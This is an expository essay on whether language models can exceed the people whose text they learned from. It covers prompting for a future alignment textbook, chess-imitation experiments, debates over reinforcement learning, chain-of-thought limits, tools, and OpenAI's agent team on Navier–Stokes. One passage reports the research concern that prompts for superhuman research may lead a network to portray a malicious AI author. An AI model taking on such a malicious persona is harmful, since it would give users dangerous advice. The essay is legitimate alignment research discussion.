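The most ambitious attempt to borrow ability from a fictional author started as a figure of speech in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, Yudkowsky argues that humanity is very unlikely to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, before it is too late. But he does not think the problem is impossible in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

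Language models continue the text they are given, so one might try prompting a model to write that textbook. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, drafted such a prompt. It describes a world that bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its GDP on alignment. These arrangements last until the year 4000, when researchers produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Over the following century, machine proof checkers verify the contents and independent researchers confirm them. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:" for the model to continue.

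Jermyn assumed a model that keeps predicting the world well whatever the prompt describes, and noted that much depended on this assumption. For an actual network, the first difficulty is that the most likely author of such a page is someone alive today. Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, points out that if the future date is only part of the prompt, nothing distinguishes a text written in 2030 from one written now by someone pretending to live in 2030. A commenter on the post searched for this kind of pretence and immediately found a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text probably wouldn't produce the textbook.

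Hubinger and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale with versions of GPT-3.5. They gave one model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and described what it would cover. The sample they print contains no solution. As they acknowledge, they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The label clearly made the text present its author as more capable, but nobody measured whether the writing itself showed more ability.

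Their evidence on future dates is weaker. They removed an example in which a future date seemed to help after further tests convinced them that the effect was not clearly real. When they asked a model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But the pattern was erratic: the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. The researchers concluded, with little confidence, that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. More recent models may behave differently.

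As remedies, they suggest that developers could label every training document with its date and web address, so that a user could later ask for a document with a future date. Developers could also train the network on documents in chronological order, so that it always has to predict text later than anything it has seen. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" would also be a good title for an April Fools' post, so a user could make a joke less likely by adding detailed technical reviews from other sites or evidence that the book did not appear on 1 April.

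Suppose all this worked, and the network was trying to predict what a far more able author would write in a textbook from the year 4000. Vinge's principle implies that it could not exactly reproduce the parts that depended on insight it lacked. Any correct textbook would do, but the network would still have to find methods that work, so Vinge's law applies. Some of the contents would also depend on experiments that nobody has run yet, and skill could no more supply those results than it could reveal a secret random number.

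A critic who commented on Jermyn's post argued that to describe what would happen over two thousand years of research, the model would have to do a comparable amount of work, or its account would drift away from anything likely to happen. If the story only helps the model generate ideas, the critic did not see why it would be safer than asking for the textbook directly.

A story about a brilliant author may still be useful, because a network imitating an ordinary author can fall well short of its own ability. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that could do some task at a superhuman level but only predicts what people today would write. If nobody today could do the task, the network will predict a failed attempt. Prompting for a more able author could remove that restriction, but it could raise performance only up to the network's own ability.

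Hubinger and colleagues also think that asking a network for more than it can do is risky. An exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it had almost certainly come from a computer. Similarly, a prompt that calls for superhuman research may lead a network to portray an AI system as the author, possibly a malicious one. The portrayed system would be no more capable than the network, but it could still do harm, just as a person doing their best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write would be a dangerous adviser.

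A simpler character in Jermyn's post shows how to separate ascribed from displayed ability. The prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher, and she does well on a set of test problems. She may be what Jermyn calls "Confused Alice", an overconfident person who happened to succeed on those problems. To make this less likely, Jermyn proposes adding to the prompt that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. This only ascribes more ability to her, but Jermyn also suggests opening the conversation by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them ourselves. If the network cannot find the proofs, Alice will fail this check even though the prompt says her solutions were confirmed.

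The method only works for answers that we know how to check, and Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2023 that formal verification covered almost none of what people would want from a powerful AI. Where performance can be measured, they suggest deciding how much to ask for by writing prompts that describe less and less likely achievements and measuring how well the network does with each, until the results stop improving. The plateau may mark the limit of the network's ability, or only of what such prompts can bring out.

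## Is the limit set by the network or by the people it learned from?

The network's ability limits every character it plays, but something must limit the network too. Vinge's law might seem to apply here as well. The network learned to continue text that people wrote, so if the law applies, the network cannot play a character more capable than the most capable of those people. No physicist character, for example, could outdo the best physicist whose work was in the training data.

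*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a LessWrong post, explains the appeal of the argument that GPT-N, meaning any future model trained to predict internet text, can't exceed human abilities. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it doesn't appear in that text, and training doesn't reward a network for being able to work it out. The same seems to be true of proofs of theorems that are too hard for people.

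The post replies that the text depends on much more than the people who typed it. Someone may copy a game between two Stockfish engines onto a web page, but the moves come from a program that can easily beat any human. A network that could play at Stockfish's level would predict that page better than one that played like a person. A commenter adds that human experts specialise, so a network that only equalled the best person in each field would be more capable overall than any living person. It wouldn't exceed the supposed limit on a task within one field, but it might on a task that combines several.

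### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, makes the stronger claim that predicting text can take more ability than writing it, even when a person wrote every word. If a web page lists a number like the fictional prodigy's 54,173,879 before its two prime factors, the page's author only had to multiply the factors, but a network predicting the page has to find them. Nobody knows a practical way to do that when the primes are large enough.

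Less contrived text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the researchers observed in the laboratory, but the network would have to predict it. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse, while the network gets a fixed amount of computation for each token.

Human error is another example, because predicting a mistake takes knowledge that making it doesn't. The predictor has to know what kinds of mistakes a person makes and when. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who becomes an actress and plays you, errors included. She can guess your errors correctly without being as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a network playing a ten-year-old may reproduce the child's mistakes without being as error-prone as the child.

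The post drew several objections. Jan Kulveit agreed that the task of predicting text isn't capped at human ability but thought parts of the argument were wrong. Kulveit distinguished systematic errors from random ones. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that causes it, which takes no more ability than the person who made the error has. Random errors are like lottery numbers, and a network with limited computation would waste it trying to predict them. Kulveit argued more generally that what training would reward in principle tells us very little about what a network will learn, since people can't predict lottery numbers however much they want to.

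Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point with a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's encrypted move before you choose yours. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random. The difficulty of perfect prediction is therefore a poor guide to the abilities of a network that predicts imperfectly.

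Christiano also expected such models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but asked how they would do their most useful thinking before then. One could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method works better, much of the model's useful ability comes from repeating steps that people take. Christiano thought direct prediction could draw on knowledge that no person has, but imitating human reasoning seemed to him more useful for most economically relevant tasks. If so, a network could stay close to human methods for a long time, even though nothing in its training task requires it to.

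Another commenter, titotal, asked how well a network would play chess if it learned from every human game and no computer games. titotal expected it to learn human chess, perhaps brilliantly, but lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the winner appeared before the moves in the training data, a good enough predictor might play superhuman chess when prompted with a win for White. titotal still thought this would be an inefficient way to get strong play.

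I think the critics are right that Yudkowsky's examples don't show how capable any particular network will become. But his main conclusion still holds, because the argument from the housewarming party works only if training stops rewarding ability at the human level, and it doesn't. We need experiments to find out whether a network surpasses the people it learned from.

### When an imitator beats its teachers

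In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) carried out something close to titotal's experiment on a small scale. They first worked out when a model can score higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data, which they call "transcendence".

In their simplified setting there are k experts. For each input x, such as a chess position, an expert chosen at random supplies the output y, such as a move. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i plays y, a network with unlimited data learns the average of the experts:

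f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

Sampling from this average is the same as picking an expert at random for each move. The network's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. If three players would score 50%, 60% and 70%, the network would score 60% on average. This is the paper's Proposition 1, and it shows that the human-limit argument is correct in one special case, a perfect imitator that samples at a temperature of 1. The proof also assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the move in every position. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption even a plain imitator might do better than its best teacher.

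Lowering the temperature changes the result because the network then favours the outputs that the experts' average makes most likely, instead of reproducing that average. This works like a majority vote among the experts. Sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the most likely output does (Proposition 2).

Suppose that a network learns from a single player. In each test position, the player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random among four inferior moves, so each mistake has a probability of 10%. A network that samples at a temperature of 1 makes mistakes as often as the player does and scores 60%. At a temperature of 0.3 it would score about 99%, and if it always took the most likely move it would score 100%, because the best move is always the most likely one. The network only has to learn that the best move is more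 common than any single mistake, without predicting the random errors that Kulveit described.

Now suppose the games come from many players, and in two of the ten positions most of them make the same mistake. A network that always picks the most likely move will make that mistake in both positions and score 80%. Lowering the temperature makes the network play worse in those positions. If 30% of the players find the best move, a network that samples will play it 30% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move will never play it.

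Players with different specialities can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and another in endgames, and each chooses at random among ten legal moves everywhere else. On a test divided equally between openings and endgames, each would find the best move 55% of the time on average. If we average the two players' move probabilities, the best move in every position gets 55% and each other move gets 5%, so the most likely move is always the best one. Proposition 4 covers this kind of case.

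To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on game records from Lichess, a free chess site. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The records gave only the moves and results, with no board, rules or ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

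At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. As the theory predicts, they surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. A tester who sampled the same weights at a temperature of 1 would have underestimated their ability. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

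Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

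The same idea may explain why the third network gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1500 is not just a noisier version of one rated 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' moves became less varied as the rating cap rose, so a vote had fewer differing errors to cancel out. But most middlegame positions are unique, so this measurement mainly covers openings and endgames. There were also only three caps to compare. I find the explanation plausible, though it needs more tests.

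Maia, a family of chess programs that each learn from human games at one rating, provides some informal support. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reports that the weaker versions play much better than the people they learned from.

These results refute the simplest claim of a human limit, but a vote can only choose among moves that somebody plays reasonably often. If every player overlooks a brilliant sacrifice, lowering the temperature makes the network even less likely to play it. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that no human expert could. Even their best networks were slightly weaker than Stockfish at its lowest tested level.

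### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers can also train a model by methods other than imitation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they give the model problems whose answers a program can check, sample several attempts at each, and adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. A correct solution earns the reward whether or not any person would have written it. Programs related to AlphaGo became superhuman at chess and go through this kind of practice, so one might expect the same of language models.

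In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so if it never solves a problem, it has no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model gets no signal from problems at the edge of its ability, where it most needs new methods. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

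Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

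Training might raise the success rate on one such problem from 1% to 60% and lower it on another from 1% to zero. On a test of these two problems, the average score with one attempt each would rise from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts each, it would fall from 92% to 50%, because the model would never solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

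A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did better than reinforcement learning, raising the score at every number of attempts.

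Yue and colleagues' paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but other researchers disputed how far its conclusion extends. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reported that reinforcement learning can find strategies the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling, if the training continues long enough. *On the Limits of RLVR* supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion with a proof that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the range of solutions the base model could already produce.

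Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a twenty-step problem right 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. One could call this an improvement in steps the model already knew, or a new ability to solve the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes the second view and argues that reinforcement learning builds complex solutions out of simpler skills in roughly this way.

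*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested the idea on three small models with two operations on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 31415 becomes 14153. The other adds three to the first digit, so 31415 becomes 61415. After supervised training, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then brought no improvement in two of the models, but raised the third's single-attempt success rate from zero to 48%.

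According to the training logs, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, and those few successes seem to have been enough for it to start improving. Qu gave 100 worked examples of combined operations to one of the models that had failed. Its score rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%, so the training did more than make it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

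Rewarding only complete solutions may be part of the problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the base model had almost no chance of producing, when the rewards are correct and frequent enough to guide the model.

Nevertheless, most of the gain in existing models seems to come from better use of abilities they already had. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty released models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer in time. When the limit was looser, most of it came from solving problems more consistently. The trained models solved some problems that the originals failed in all eight attempts, but after subtracting the reverse cases, these added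 at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only about five held up under further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

The changes can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model alongside its trained version on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, a program inserted the trained model's token. Training had raised the score from 10% to 19%, and the inserted tokens recovered 90% of that improvement while making up about 4% of the text. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% on its own.

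Under the definition of network ability used so far, that 35% counts as the base model's ability, because forcing the first word only changes the context. The rest of the recovered gain depended on choices made by a second network. A prompt might lead the base model to make those choices itself, but the fixed rules the researchers tried for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit.

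As of late 2026, researchers still disagree about the general question, for practical reasons. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a trained model does something new, researchers usually can't tell whether the behaviour was absent before, rare, or present somewhere in the original training data. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about which kinds of post-training narrow a model's range.

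Qu's answer, that the effect of training depends on what the model can already do, seems the most reasonable to me. If the model sometimes succeeds at a task, training mainly makes it succeed more reliably. Training can also produce combinations of skills that were previously out of practical reach, provided the model has the component skills and at least an occasional success to learn from. However, Qu's models had fewer than two billion parameters and Yang's largest had 32 billion, so we should be cautious about applying these findings to the most capable systems.

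Which network is more capable also depends on how many attempts each is allowed. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained network was more capable with one attempt, but the original was often more capable with 256, provided that something could pick out the correct answer.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers a direct test of whether a model is limited by the people it learned from. No author in the training data has published a solution to an open problem, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* speculated that a future model might write a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, if the prompt announced a proof that people had already verified extensively. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis. But people may have helped produce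 that proof, so we should also consider a second result from the same month.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes such as the cube, in any number of dimensions. On an ordinary cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture held that there is always a fairly short route, whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts counted the conjecture among the field's two big open problems. OpenAI released an AI solution to the other on the same day.

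On this task, whatever character the network was playing produced a disproof that no human author in its training data had written. Mathematicians had chosen the problem long before and a separate program checked the answer, so a novelist's tricks can't account for the result. Nobody had written a disproof before, so the network can't have recited one or found it by taking a majority vote of mathematicians' answers. It may well have combined steps that different specialists already knew.

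The disproof is a clear exception to the supposed limit, and one exception is enough to refute it because the limit was meant to hold for every task. The result doesn't make the network better than people at everything, or even at all of mathematics. A mathematician with another fifty years might have found the same disproof, just as a person with enough time could work through Deep Blue's program by hand.

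Whichever side is right in the dispute over reinforcement learning, the people a network learned from don't set its limit. If such training only brings out what a model could already do, then a network that had learned from text could already, at least occasionally, do mathematics beyond anything those people had written. If the training adds new ability, then practice with a checker took the network past them. In both cases, the character that wrote the disproof was no more able than the network, so Vinge's law holds if the network is counted as the author.

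## Longer reasoning, tools and many copies

A network's ability at a task is defined only for a given token budget. The network behind OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture would have scored zero with a budget of one token, even with the same weights, because the disproof takes many tokens to write.

A larger budget can lower a particular character's score but not the network's ability, because a character can leave part of the budget unused. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 long sums and products. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 23 right when it answered directly and 3 when it reasoned first.

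### A single pass

A transformer is a stack of layers, and the text goes through the stack once for each new token. Within one pass, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A longer question lets the network do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can build on one another.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this limit with a problem that amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations. The network reads a list of rotations and has to output the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how many there are of each kind isn't enough. Without writing anything down, small networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations respectively.

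Networks that learned to write down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, even on the longest lists tested, which had 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing among 60 orientations would give. Filler makes the text longer but doesn't help because the network needs each note to carry a result into the next pass, where it can use all its layers again.

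Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out in general how much such written steps, called a chain of thought, can add. Without them, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the question, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the question's length. If standard conjectures hold, transformers without written steps can't always decide whether a route exists between two points in a city of one-way streets.

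A few written steps add little. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length (about ten steps for a thousand tokens), a transformer still cannot solve the street problem. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the turns of the rotating object. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the length (the class P).

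These results show that suitable weights exist for a somewhat idealised transformer, but not that training will find them. They also concern questions of unlimited length, so we can't infer from them whether a particular network can answer a twenty-token question.

### One multiplication, with and without working

Suppose a network has to multiply 4,827 by 3,659. If it may write out its working, it can produce four lines:

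4,827 × 9 = 43,443

4,827 × 50 = 241,350

4,827 × 600 = 2,896,200

4,827 × 3,000 = 14,481,000

Adding them gives 17,661,993. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out that each small step of this method needs only two digits and a carry. The network can do one such step at a time and look back at what it has written.

If the network doesn't write out the working, it has to compute much more before each digit of the answer. To get the thousands digit of 17,661,993, which is 1, it needs ten products of single digits, from 7 × 9 up to 4 × 9, and all the carries from the columns to the right.

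In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers without showing any working. Ordinary training gave less than 1% accuracy, even with twelve layers. But a two-layer network reached 100% when the researchers included the working in its training examples at first and then removed it a few tokens at a time. So a network that can't multiply without working may not have learned how, even though its design allows it. Multiplying without working is theoretically possible too, since multiplication is in TC⁰.

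The reasoning budget makes a large difference in leading models too. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on multiplying numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that didn't reason first did very poorly, and none got more than about 60% of the digits right before its first error. Results improved only when the models could reason at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tool use.

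By late 2026, such problems were no longer hard for the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Sol got every product right in Mohsenvand's test, which went up to 20 digits, with at most 32,768 tokens per answer. Five open-weight models got between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems right, and most of their failures happened because they ran out of tokens. Their scores are lower bounds for that token limit and don't show how the models would do with twice as many tokens.

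He and colleagues also had four open models reason through school and competition mathematics problems, then deleted the reasoning and forced the models to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, apparently because the models only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. These models had learned to reason before answering, so a different prompt might get better immediate answers from them.

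When a model plays a ten-year-old who blurts out a guess and a professor who writes a page of working, both characters may have the same token budget, but the professor uses much more of it. Some of the professor's advantage may come from the extra writing rather than the role. A tester could check this by having both characters write the same amount.

### Many attempts

A network with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on each try and k is the number of tries.

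The formula applies to one problem at a time, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies it to each problem and averages the results. Suppose a network averages 2% on a test because it solves half the problems 4% of the time and never solves the other half. In 100 tries, it will solve about 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. Putting the 2% average into the formula would wrongly give 87%.

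Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) calls it the primary measure of a model's reasoning capacity. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the coverage of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a set of mathematics problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000.

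But a user who receives 10,000 answers still has to choose one, and a majority vote won't select a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. When the researchers took the most common answer, or used a second model to score the answers, the success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference between coverage and the success rate after selection. This gap can be wide even with few attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 16 on a hard set of problems raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the success rate of a trained selector rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

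Coverage alone is a poor definition of ability, because guessing also produces it. A program that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries. With enough tries it would also produce the secret ten-digit number, but it could not identify the correct try.

Not all coverage is luck, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to school mathematics problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. The network could evidently produce good solutions to those problems. On hard ones, where good solutions are rare, it couldn't reliably give a good solution without some way of selecting it from the rest.

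For some tasks, a program can pick from the attempts. A proof checker can test thousands of attempted proofs, and software often comes with tests that a repair has to pass. On a benchmark of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The tests aren't perfect either, and for 11.3% of the problems they gave inconsistent results on the same code.

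Sometimes the network can identify the correct answer itself. For example, if it guesses that 7,919 is a factor of 54,173,879, it can divide and check for a remainder. A correct answer found this way counts towards the network's own ability, as long as the budget includes the tokens it spent on checking. If the tester instead picks out the correct answer with an answer key, the result is only the most that any method of selection could have achieved with those attempts.

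### Tools, documents and helpers

When a network passes 4,827 × 3,659 to a calculator and copies the result, the calculator does the multiplication. The network still has to recognise which calculation the problem needs and use the result properly. We can credit the whole system with the correct answer without crediting the network with long multiplication.

Paper, by contrast, holds the digits but does no arithmetic. Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, comes between the two. It adds a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, to Qwen3.5-0.8B and gives the network an external sheet of digits. At each step the network receives only three cells of the sheet and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. A conventional program writes these on the sheet and moves to the next cells. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 steps.

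The network can receive only 2,446 different views of the sheet, so Mohsenvand tested it on all of them, and it answered every one correctly. Together with a proof in Lean, this shows that the network will make no mistakes in a calculation of any length, as long as the surrounding program works as intended. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in the comparison, while GPT-6.1 Sol, a far larger model, solved 217.

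The network does all the single-column arithmetic, while the program tracks the position in the calculation and, in division, also runs the outer loop of the method. I would therefore credit the network with single-column arithmetic, and the system of network and program with multiplication at any length. The network with the adapter is a different network from the original Qwen3.5-0.8B, which passed only 12 of the 2,446 views and so deserves credit for neither ability.

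We can test what each part of a system contributes by changing one part at a time. If a much weaker network does equally well with the same tool, the tool probably does the hard part of the task. If the score drops sharply, the stronger network was contributing something the tool couldn't supply. Sometimes neither part can do the task alone, and then only the system has the ability.

The same reasoning applies to supplied documents. A page that explains long multiplication gives the network a method, but the network still has to carry it out. Search tools also remove limits that come from missing information. Any competent character can name the secret ten-digit number if it can open a web page that contains it, though no character can do so unaided.

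Testers can easily overlook how much a human helper contributes. If a user asks a four-option question and replies "No, try again" after each wrong answer, the network can reach the right one by the fourth try just by trying each option in turn, because the user is the one who identifies the right answer. A user who says "Your third line has a sign error" also supplies part of the solution. A tester who wants to measure the network alone has to fix in advance what the helper may say, or leave the helper out.

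### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents found the proof. Each agent was a running copy of a model with access to tools.

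The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to one another. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the work on this problem had used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost of the computing at several million dollars.

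If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of work in total. The time matters as well as the number of agents. He and colleagues prove that any fixed number of passes through a transformer still has the basic limits of a single pass, so copies that each answered immediately and then voted would have those limits too. OpenAI's agents could write for days and use messages to build on one another's results, as a single network builds on its own written steps.

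People also steered the run. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. According to OpenAI, the later prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the staff seem mainly to have decided where to direct the agents' effort.

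Quanta Magazine reports that the agents' proof also relied heavily on an earlier strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a breakdown out of infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. Their version needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem, so the remaining difficulty was keeping the force smooth.

Credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work the two had done using its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The answer matters more for who deserves credit than for what the network could do, because anything the network learned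 in training was part of its ability by the time it ran.

The budget also depends on how we describe the task. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and several others, using about 300 billion tokens. If the task is to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, the budget is about 130 billion tokens, plus whatever went into the solution the agents received. If the task is to solve at least one famous problem out of several, the failed efforts also count, as failed attempts do in repeated sampling.

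### Can a character outgrow its network?

Suppose the prompts had cast the whole team as one fictional mathematician who works on the Navier–Stokes problem for four days and then announces a proof. The mathematician might seem more able than the network, because a single copy of the same network with a minute to answer would almost certainly fail.

That comparison gives the mathematician a much larger budget. Let b be the budget of the full run and b′ a smaller one. The inequality between characters and networks bounds the mathematician's expected score with budget b by A(b, T), the network's ability with that same budget, but not by A(b′, T). If b′ is a single token, A(b′, T) is zero, because nobody can write the proof in one token, and the mathematician's expected score with budget b easily exceeds it.

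The run shows that the full budget was enough for Navier–Stokes, but a much smaller one might have been enough too. OpenAI doesn't report how a single agent, or a team of 100, would have done with the same tools and starting material.

OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and other models helped to combine ideas and check the proof. The upper bound on the fictional mathematician's ability is therefore the best that the whole system of models, tools and human decisions could do with that budget.

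The mathematician could still seem to become more able during the run, because by the fourth day the agents would have had lemmas and failed approaches to draw on that nobody had on the first. These findings were in their notes and messages, not in the weights. A fresh copy of the network that received the notes might finish the proof within an hour, but a tester who counted only that hour would leave out nearly all the work behind the proof.

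## What happens inside a network that plays a weak chess player

When a network plays the character of a ten-year-old and answers the question about the falling stone incorrectly, it may have worked out the right answer and then written a childish one, or it may never have worked out the right answer. The reply looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine the network's activations to tell which happened. Chess is the clearest setting for this.

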